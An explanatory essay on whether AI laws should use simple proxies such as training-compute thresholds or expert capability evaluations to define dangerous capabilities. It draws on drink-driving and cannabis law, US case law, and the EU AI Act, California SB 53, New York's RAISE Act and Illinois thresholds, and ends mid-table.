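# Defining Dangerous AI Capabilities in Law: Simple Measurable Proxies or Scientific Evaluation

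## What is a measurable proxy for a dangerous AI capability?

A measurable proxy is an easily measured quantity that lawmakers use in place of the danger they worry about. With artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is usually a dangerous capability, meaning something a system can do that would enable severe harm, such as materially helping a novice make a biological weapon. The best-known proxy for such capabilities is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a system.

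Suppose a company has just trained a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A law could assess this model in two ways. An official could ask the company for its count of operations and compare it with a limit in the statute, say 10²⁶. The model is over the limit, so the law applies, and the official can establish this with no knowledge of biology and little of computer science. Alternatively, the statute could require biologists and AI researchers to test whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. They might give people without laboratory training harmless tasks that resemble steps towards a weapon, let half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far the two groups get.

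Officials who compare the same count with the same limit will agree on whether a model exceeds it, while experts may disagree about what the experiment's results mean. But the experiment provides direct evidence about weapons, and the count is relevant only if models with more training also tend to be more dangerous.

### From inputs to risk

Debates about AI law often conflate a model's inputs, its test scores, its dangerous capabilities and the risk it poses. Inputs are the resources a developer uses to build the model, chiefly computation, data and money. Test scores are results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. A dangerous capability is more specific than a good score because it concerns a particular kind of severe harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined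 with its severity.

The case for using inputs as a proxy is that more computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm, so computation gives some indication of harm. Koessler and colleagues accept this reasoning but call training computation a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because capabilities are already an imperfect proxy and computation is one step further removed. Either step can fail, since training a model with more computation may not make it more capable, and a more capable model may not be more dangerous.

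Greater inputs may not bring higher test scores, at least in coding. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might inspect AI companies, warns that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area despite poor results on general benchmarks. For example, a model trained only on genetic sequences would fail a school history exam but might still help someone design a pathogen.

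The risk a model poses depends on more than its capability. If the imagined model really can help a novice, the company could offer it only through a website that blocks questions about pathogens and watches for suspicious users, or it could publish the model for anyone to download and alter. The model's capability is the same in both cases, but the risk is very different. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Koessler and colleagues add that risk also depends on the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, and on how well society has prepared. The same model poses less danger in a country where suppliers check every order for synthetic DNA than in one where they do not.

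A law could limit risk directly instead of using a proxy. Aviation regulators in the United States do this. Koessler and colleagues cite their rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation has long records and well-understood failure modes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, observes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that AI has neither, and estimates of its risk remain unreliable. The quantities a law could limit therefore tend to be harder to measure the closer they are to the harm.

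### How developers train and test a model

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, however fast the machines perform them. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, with a capital S, which measures how many of these operations a machine performs each second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while 10,000 such chips running at their full rate without a break would need about 116 days.

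Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to perform tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

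Post-training can change a model a great deal. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes in predicting text after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house index of overall capability, according to figures from Kaplan in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Developers can also use computation after training by letting a model work longer on each answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that this "test-time compute" and reinforcement learning have both become more important relative to pretraining.

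A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do. Unlike with an ordinary benchmark, evaluators interpret the results against a stated route to harm. For example, a high score on a virology exam is weak evidence by itself that a model could help someone make a weapon. It becomes useful evidence once somebody has set out the steps a novice would have to take and identified which of them the model makes easier.

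In evaluation, uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than with the other resources available to them, which is why half of the novices in the imagined experiment get a search engine. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a system's best performance, through careful prompts, extra tools or further training. A model that fails when an evaluator asks it a question once, in plain words, may succeed with software and several attempts.

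Evaluation results help determine whether a system has reached a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards or restrictions apply. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. It says thresholds of this kind are the most common in companies' own safety policies.

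### Fixed rules, open standards and technical standards

A fixed rule is a law whose content is fully set before anyone acts. For example, children's products in the United States may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach, and a manufacturer can look up that limit before making a toy.

An open standard is a law whose requirements somebody has to work out case by case. Examples include a ban on "unreasonable risk" and the duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which began in British workplace safety law in 1974. Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk usually meets the second test once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Somebody has to examine a particular factory to determine what that test requires of it.

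A technical standard, by contrast, is a published specification of how to test or build something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes thousands of them, some on risk management.

The word "standard" is ambiguous on its own, because writers on AI use it for all of these and for other things too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says 10²⁶ FLOP has become "a standard for additional scrutiny". A lawyer would call that number a fixed rule, which is nearly the opposite of an open standard. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks for "an industry standard", meaning a limit on development that competing companies would all accept. Someone who reads that a law "relies on standards" therefore still has to find out whether that means a judge's sense of what is reasonable, an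 ISO document or a number.

### Triggers and verdicts

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report sorts the possible quantities for AI by whether they describe the developer (its number of employees), the cost of development (training compute), the model (its test results) or the impact (its number of users).

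Thresholds also differ in what happens to those who cross them. Some are triggers, which require those who cross them to report to the authorities or undergo tests. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets come under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, but they stay open. Others are verdicts, which prohibit a product from existing or being sold. A toy with too much lead cannot legally be sold, and officials don't assess whether that particular toy is harmful.

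Under the European Union's AI Act, training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP triggers extra duties for its developer, including evaluations and incident reports. One reason to use compute as a trigger is that a company can estimate it before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Koessler and colleagues want compute thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter" for closer scrutiny, and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

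*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes the other use, a compute threshold at which development has to pause. Pachocki's limit would also be a stopping point, but companies would impose it on themselves by committing not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

A law can block or ban AI models without relying on a number. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them. It also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw "superintelligent" AI altogether. Choosing between a measurable proxy and an evaluation is therefore separate from deciding whether the result should trigger further scrutiny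 or determine if the model is allowed.

Any threshold can be over-inclusive, catching harmless systems, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. Suppose the imagined model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is harmless. If crossing the 10²⁶ line only triggers testing, the company loses some weeks to tests and paperwork, and the tests reveal the mistake. If crossing the line is treated as a verdict that the model is dangerous, the company can't release it, the public loses whatever good it would have done, and no later step in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

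Now suppose that a much smaller model, well under the line, could help a novice with a weapon. If the line is a trigger for testing, nobody has to test this model, which is serious because the regulator then has no test results with which to correct the error. If the line is a verdict on whether a model is dangerous, the model is permitted. A legislature that fears such misses can set a trigger low and accept more unnecessary tests, but setting a verdict low would ban more harmless models.

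People weigh the two errors differently. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would much rather their definition cover some harmless research than miss capability research.

### Three tests for a legal number

A proxy can be judged by whether it tracks the danger, whether a non-expert can apply it, and whether it still works when people try to get around it. The lead limit for toys does well on all three because lead is itself the poison, a laboratory can measure its concentration, and a manufacturer can only lower the reading by taking lead out of the toy. Proxies for dangerous AI capabilities are less directly linked to the harm, so each of the three criteria needs separate evidence.

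How well a proxy tracks danger depends on both kinds of error, because a number can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones at the same time. How easy it is to apply depends partly on three questions that Bommasani and colleagues raise: when the quantity can first be measured, how far people agree on the method, and whether outsiders can check the result. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but evaluation results arrive only after development, and the number of users is known only after release. On outside checks, Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies may widely fail to comply when each decides for itself whether the law covers it, as happened under an earlier AI policy in New York.

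The third test is whether the proxy still tracks the danger after the law has passed. A number that tracked it well before the law may stop doing so once companies have a reason to lower the number without lowering the danger. Westover and Sheffield ask for a definition that holds up even when companies adjust or relabel their activities to escape it. They also ask that restricting the activity really slow AI progress and that reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify a case, which are demands much like the other two tests. They note that a very crude definition, which counts everything an AI company does, would meet all their demands. It would be simple to apply and hard to evade, but it would also cover safety research and ordinary product work.

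A quantity that meets one requirement for a good proxy may fail another. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts training compute, which can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, with statistics on how people use a model after release, which may reflect risk well but are hard to collect.

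## When does a fixed number make better law than expert judgement?

Louis Kaplow's economic theory of lawmaking, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), argues that fixed rules usually cost more to write than open standards, because the legislature has to work out in advance what people should do. Open standards cost more to apply, he argues, because judges have to work this out afterwards in each case, and people who want to obey the law have to guess what the judges will decide.

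Whether a fixed number or expert judgement takes less effort overall depends largely on how often people apply the law. Millions of drivers use a busy road each year, so it is worth studying the road once and putting up a speed limit sign. Writing detailed rules for a chemical that one factory uses once a decade would waste most of a legislature's effort.

### Costs and errors

A simple inequality captures the core of the argument. Let D be the cost of drafting a law, a the cost of applying it once (including what people spend on finding out what it requires of them), e the average cost of mistakes per application, and n the number of applications. With the subscript 1 for a fixed rule and 2 for an open standard, the fixed rule is cheaper when

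D₁ + n(a₁ + e₁) < D₂ + n(a₂ + e₂)

or, with the drafting costs collected on the left,

D₁ − D₂ < n[(a₂ − a₁) − (e₁ − e₂)].

The left side is the extra cost of writing the number into law. The square bracket is the saving each time someone applies the number, minus the cost of any extra mistakes.

An example from drink-driving, with invented figures, shows how the choice can depend on the number of cases. Researching and drafting a blood-alcohol limit costs $20 million, while drafting an open standard, a ban on "driving while unfit", costs $1 million. A breath test costs $50, and a hearing on whether a driver was unfit costs $2,000. The limit leads to somewhat more mistakes, since some people drive well above it and others drive badly below it, so errors cost $300 per case under the limit and $200 under the open standard. The limit pays for itself after about 10,300 cases, and over three million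 cases it saves more than $5 billion. With only ten cases at the same rates, the limit would cost about $20 million and the open standard about $1 million.

But an AI case would cost far more than a drink-driving case. Suppose a law covers ten developers with one model each. Checking a developer's computing records costs $100,000, and a full expert evaluation with a hearing costs $3 million. The table shows the results, again using invented figures.

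| Invented case | Applications | Fixed rule | Open standard | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving | 3 million | $20m + 3m × $350 = $1,070m | $1m + 3m × $2,200 = $6,601m | Fixed rule |
| AI, equal error costs (left out of both totals) | 10 | $20m + 10 × $0.1m = $21m | $1m + 10 × $3m = $31m | Fixed rule |
| AI, number makes one more mistake per 100 models, at $1bn each | 10 | $20m + 10 × $10.1m = $121m | $1m + 10 × $3m = $31m | Open standard |

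If the number and the experts are equally accurate, the number is better by $10 million even with ten developers. But if each mistake costs $1 billion, that advantage disappears once the number leads to one more mistake per thousand models than the experts make. In the last row the square bracket is negative, so applying the number to more models would make the result worse. The result would reverse just as quickly if the experts made more mistakes.

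The costs of drafting and hearings therefore matter much less for a technology that could cause disasters than they do on the roads. Kaplow's point about frequency is the usual economic argument for numbers, but it helps little in deciding how to regulate a handful of AI developers. That decision should depend mainly on whether the number or the experts would classify more models correctly.

Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, and returns to the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). An evaluation can be a fixed rule if the statute lists the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark. A judge deciding after the event how much training compute was too much would be applying an open standard, even though it had only one variable. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion come largely from a lack of detail. A speed limit that changed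 with rain and traffic would be wrong less often than a single limit, and the authorities could still post it in advance. So a legislature that finds training compute too crude could write a more detailed rule instead of leaving the whole question to experts after the event, though that rule would take more work to draft.

### Why a number might suit ten developers anyway

The figure of ten may be too low, because everyone who trains a model has to find out whether the law applies, including universities and start-ups far below the limit. They can check a compute threshold in a minute but might need a lawyer to apply an open standard. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts this as one of the main attractions of compute, since a high enough threshold exempts small companies and academics. The number of cases also depends on where the legislature sets the threshold. The same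 article reports that only two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and that more than 200 had by the time it was written.

A fixed number also lets developers know whether the law will apply to a model before they spend money building it. A company that can see months ahead that it will cross the limit can change its plans or prepare for the tests, whereas under an open standard it may learn that a model is unlawful only after building it. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily look up its content before they act than when its content is decided afterwards. Even a large AI company's lawyers cannot tell it how a judge will view a capability that nobody has yet observed.

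Precedent normally reduces this uncertainty. Once a court has decided that a certain type of ladder is unreasonably dangerous, other manufacturers know how the open standard applies to that type, and the standard works more like a fixed rule. But with ten AI developers, courts would decide few cases, and each might concern a model that was obsolete by the time of the judgment.

An official can also act on a compute count as soon as training passes the limit, while an evaluation may take weeks and a contested hearing much longer. But a fixed limit becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained at the limit eighteen months later with a quarter of the compute. A legislature that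 lowered the limit to keep up would have to repeat much of the drafting work each time, and that work would be spread over far fewer than three million cases.

Governments are also short of people who can judge AI systems. A regulator with five good evaluators could not examine every model on the market, but it could use a number to decide which ones they should examine. This shortage is a good argument for using a number to trigger tests. It is a weaker argument for letting the number settle whether a model is dangerous, because a lack of experts doesn't make the number more accurate.

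An open standard also invites lobbying. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to fight an unfavourable judgement, and it knows far more than the regulator about what the model can do and what safeguards would cost. It can use those advantages each time the standard is applied. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover discuss Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They think companies could game such a limit, but less easily than a promise to write a viable safety case (a developer's structured argument that its system is safe), because perplexity is a concrete metric.

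Companies can also lobby over a number, and when there are only ten of them, each can work out which limit would spare it and burden its rivals. But they have to persuade the legislature while it is drafting the law, when competitors and the public can see the proposed figure. Competitors and the public usually cannot see what is proposed in private talks about a single company's model.

### What courts need from the law

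Plaintiffs are already asking American courts to restrain AI developers without relying on a numerical threshold. On 12 November 2026, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and also allege a public nuisance. Both are open standards that long predate AI. In separate lawsuits, eight states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are "aligned with human values".

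Even if the plaintiffs win, somebody will have to define what the companies may not build. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a federal injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A company engineer could not tell from the words "most advanced" whether next week's training run was lawful. A judge who began with an open standard might therefore have to write a number into the order.

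The constitutional guarantee of due process likewise requires a statute to give fair notice of what it forbids, and judges can strike down a law that is too vague. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the locality, because contractors could not tell which rate or locality applied.

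In the 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit on many highways and required only that drivers keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour but did not say what speed would have been lawful. The Montana Supreme Court held in *State v. Stanko* (1998) that the rule was too vague, and the legislature brought back numerical limits the next year.

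AI developers would find it harder to win such a case. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, where businesses can be expected to consult the law in advance, and in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) struck down a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes carrying a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court objected that judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk, but it saw no general problem with applying words like "substantial risk" to what somebody had actually done.

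A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk would therefore probably survive a legal challenge, at least if the penalties were civil and the court could examine the particular model and its test results. A law that made it a crime to begin training a model that "could become dangerous" would be more vulnerable, because the developer would have to predict the capabilities of a model that didn't yet exist.

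### Does a FLOP count spare a court the experts?

Cases decided under an open standard usually involve expert witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, whether technical standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in 2023, requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's reliability requirements.

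If the experiment with novices and search engines were offered as evidence at trial, the company's lawyers would ask whether success at harmless laboratory tasks predicts success at making a weapon. Nobody could give an error rate, because nobody can ethically run the real experiment. If the judge excluded the study, the government might lose without the court ever deciding whether the model was dangerous. But Rule 702 governs trials, and an agency writing a regulation can generally consider evidence that a trial judge would keep from a jury.

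A compute limit avoids arguments about whether a model could help build a weapon, but disputes over the limit would still require experts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed way to measure training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts activities such as fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. If a company used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its final pretraining run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, then under a limit of 10²⁶ its model would be legal if only the pretraining run counted and illegal if the rest did too. Both sides would call experts to argue about which operations to count and how much of the chips' capacity had been used.

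Still, this is a better dispute for a court to have. The experts would be arguing about something that happened in known data centres and left records, whereas weapons experts would have to predict what unknown people might manage to do. Many cases wouldn't need a hearing, because a model trained with ten times the limit is over it on any reasonable count. And no one would have to prove in each case that 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous, because the legislature would already have decided to treat it as dangerous.

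Courts may also consider compute when no statute mentions it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges with no specialised knowledge of AI might use it as one sign of risk under existing law. In a negligence case, for example, the use of very large amounts of compute might help show that a developer could have foreseen the harm. The amount of compute would be one piece of evidence among several, and the developer could call its own experts to explain why it meant little for the model in question.

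A statute's wording also affects how much power an agency has. For forty years, American judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

Suppose a statute covers models with "dangerous capabilities", and an agency reads this to include models that help people write persuasive propaganda. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether that reading was correct. A statute that set a limit in training FLOP would leave less to interpret, though a court might still have to decide what counts as "training". Congress could also expressly give the agency power to set and revise the limit, and a court would then check whether the agency had stayed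 within that power and given good reasons. Courts can still defer to agencies on facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and *Loper Bright* left that case standing. An agency would therefore find it easier to defend its finding that a model can help make a weapon than its interpretation of "dangerous".

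### How alcohol became a number

Most of these problems arose earlier in drink-driving law. It began with open standards such as driving "while intoxicated". American states then treated a high blood-alcohol level as evidence of intoxication, which the driver could contest, and later made driving above a set limit an offence in itself. In most states that limit is now 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

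Good data on crashes supported the change. In the early 1960s, Robert Borkenstein led a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, that compared nearly 6,000 drivers who had crashed with more than 7,000 who had not, and found that crash risk rose steeply with blood alcohol. Richard Blomberg and colleagues later did a similar study in California and Florida for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. After adjusting for age and other differences, they estimated that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 was about 1.4 times as likely to crash as a sober driver, rising to 2.7 times at 0.08, 4.8 times at 0.10 and 22 times at 0.15. In a later NHTSA study in Virginia Beach, Richard Compton and Amy Berning found about twice the risk at 0.05, four times at 0.08 and twelve times at 0.15.

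The two sets of estimates differ a good deal, but in both, risk rises with blood alcohol and doesn't jump suddenly at 0.08. Researchers could tell legislators how fast the risk grew, but legislators had to decide how much of it to allow. Utah chose to allow less than the other states when it lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018. NHTSA later reported that Utah's rate of fatal crashes was 19.8% lower in 2019 than in 2016, compared with a 5.6% fall in the rest of the country. That is encouraging for the lower limit, though one year of results from one state can't rule out other causes.

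Drivers objected that the legal blood-alcohol limit gave them no real notice because they couldn't know their own level. The California Supreme Court rejected this in *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), reasoning that someone who has drunk enough to approach the limit knows they are taking a chance. An AI developer would have a weaker complaint about a compute threshold, since it can estimate its training compute in advance much more accurately than a driver can estimate their blood alcohol.

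A more effective defence was to challenge the measurement. Police usually test breath, but the law at first referred only to blood. The machines converted breath readings to blood levels using the assumption that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. That ratio varies between people, and in one person over time. If a driver's true ratio was 1,500, a reading of 0.08 would correspond to a blood level of about 0.057, well under the limit. Defendants hired experts to testify to this, so courts again had to hear the scientific arguments that the fixed limit was supposed to keep out.

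California's legislature responded by redefining the offence, setting the limit at 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood or per 210 litres of breath, which builds the ratio of 2,100 into the law. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the state's supreme court held that evidence about a driver's personal ratio was now irrelevant to this charge, because the breath reading alone was enough for guilt. The legislature had moved the proxy one step further from the harm to make the offence easier to prove.

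The change was defensible because breath alcohol also tracks impairment well, and the conversion error is modest compared with the rise in risk. It did not extend to the older offence of driving under the influence, which still depended on whether alcohol had impaired the driver. In *People v. McNeal* (2009), the same court therefore allowed evidence about the conversion on that charge.

Courts still needed expert evidence under the new definition, because defence lawyers began challenging the breath-testing machines. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled inadmissible breath tests from machines that police had calibrated without checking the temperature with the required thermometer. The failure affected more than 20,000 tests. A court applying a compute limit should expect similar arguments over logs and software, even if the statute defines every term.

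### Why the same approach failed for cannabis

When American states began to legalise cannabis, several set a blood limit for drivers, as they had for alcohol. Washington made it an offence to drive with 5 nanograms or more of THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, per millilitre of blood. A laboratory can measure this accurately, and a jury can compare the result with the limit as easily as it can for alcohol.

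Blood THC is a much weaker measure of a driver's impairment, though. It peaks within minutes of smoking and then falls quickly, while the person may remain impaired for hours. By the time the police have stopped a driver and found someone to draw blood, the level may be low even if the driving was dangerous. Someone who uses cannabis every day can also have THC in their blood long after the effects have worn off. NHTSA told Congress in *Marijuana-Impaired Driving* (2017) that blood THC levels and the degree of impairment do not appear to be closely related.

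In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Barry Logan and colleagues examined records of about 600 arrested drivers who had THC but no alcohol or other drugs in their blood. They found no THC level that separated impaired drivers from sober ones, and concluded that science did not support any fixed limit of this kind.

The crash data are also much weaker for THC than for alcohol. In Virginia Beach, Compton and Berning found that drivers with THC in their blood were 25% more likely to crash than those without, but the difference disappeared once they took account of age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. This result may understate the danger of driving soon after smoking cannabis, because a driver who smoked the day before may count as positive, which dilutes any effect among those who smoked an hour before. A poor proxy also makes it harder to find out how dangerous the underlying behaviour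 is.

Washington's supreme court still upheld the state's limit in *State v. Fraser* (2022), where a driver argued that the 5-nanogram line was arbitrary. The court accepted that THC levels do not track impairment as alcohol levels do. But the law needed only a reasonable connection to public safety, and the limit had some connection to recent use. Judges may therefore enforce a poor proxy for years, so surviving a lawsuit would not show that a compute limit is a good one.

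Britain's THC limit is even less closely tied to impairment. In 2013 an expert panel advised the government to set it at 5 micrograms per litre of blood, the same as Washington's limit. The government chose 2, as part of what it called a zero-tolerance approach to illegal drugs. Such a limit is easier to defend if the aim is to stop people driving after taking cannabis, whether or not they are impaired. A legislature could likewise defend a compute limit as a way to slow AI development in general. It would then need less evidence that models above the limit are dangerous, but it would have to be open about having chosen a different aim.

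### When a proxy can replace the harm

A laboratory can measure both alcohol and THC accurately, but a legal limit works better for alcohol because the reading rises and falls roughly with the driver's impairment and means something similar in most people. Experienced drinkers hide the effects better than others, but few people drive as well at a blood alcohol level of 0.15 as they do sober. The same THC reading can come from someone who has just smoked or someone who last smoked several days ago. Training compute has a comparable problem if a small model trained on biological data is more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

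The relationship between the number and the danger also has to last. Alcohol affects drivers today much as it did in Grand Rapids in the 1960s, so legislators can rely on old studies. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, a study of how compute relates to danger will be out of date within a year or two.

The larger difference is in the evidence about harm. Road-safety researchers could compare thousands of drivers who had crashed with thousands who had not, and the resulting curve of crash risk against blood alcohol made the 0.08 limit defensible. AI has no such record of catastrophes, so nobody can yet plot their frequency against training compute. Researchers can relate compute only to other proxies, such as test scores. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that training compute has a fairly smooth relationship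 with a model's prediction error and a less predictable one with its practical capabilities.

The mistakes caused by a fixed limit are also tolerable in drink-driving law. A driver wrongly convicted at 0.08 may lose a licence and pay a fine, which is serious for that person but not for the country. Prosecutors can still charge a driver at 0.06 who was weaving across the road, because the states kept the older offence of impaired driving alongside the numerical limit. A law based on a compute limit would not cover a dangerous model below it unless the legislature gave somebody a similar power to act on other evidence.

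## Which numbers do AI laws use, and how are they calculated?

The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, use training compute to decide which AI models their laws cover. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the states' threshold is 10²⁶. Developers usually calculate the figure themselves, and whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on which parts of its development they include.

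### The European limits

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it classifies any model that has them as posing "systemic risk". The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

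The act puts lighter duties on providers of all general-purpose models, but its articles contain no number for deciding which models those are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must normally document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

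The limit of 10²³ FLOP is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, because its task is too narrow, while a model below the limit can qualify in exceptional cases if it performs a wide range of tasks. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Academics and non-profit groups had trained several models in its earlier list of examples with less than 10²³ FLOP, purely for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the act should cover.

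The European Commission generally treats a company that alters somebody else's model as the provider of the altered model if the alteration took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For example, if the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one that doesn't. The Commission acknowledges that few alterations are large enough at present, and says the rule is mainly for the future.

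### One limit in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and designs for general use. Anyone who trains a frontier model must release it with a short public report that covers its intended uses, among other things. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

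A developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.

The revenue limit also determines who can be fined. California's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have duties under SB 53, but would not face those penalties for neglecting them.

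New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two limits and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original version mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The amendments matched the definition to California's. They also added the $500 million revenue limit and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

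Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which copies both limits and adds a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, so a company can mostly rely on a single calculation for all of them. Large developers in Illinois must file a disclosure statement from 2027, and the framework and audit are required from 2028.

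| Law | Number | What is counted | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
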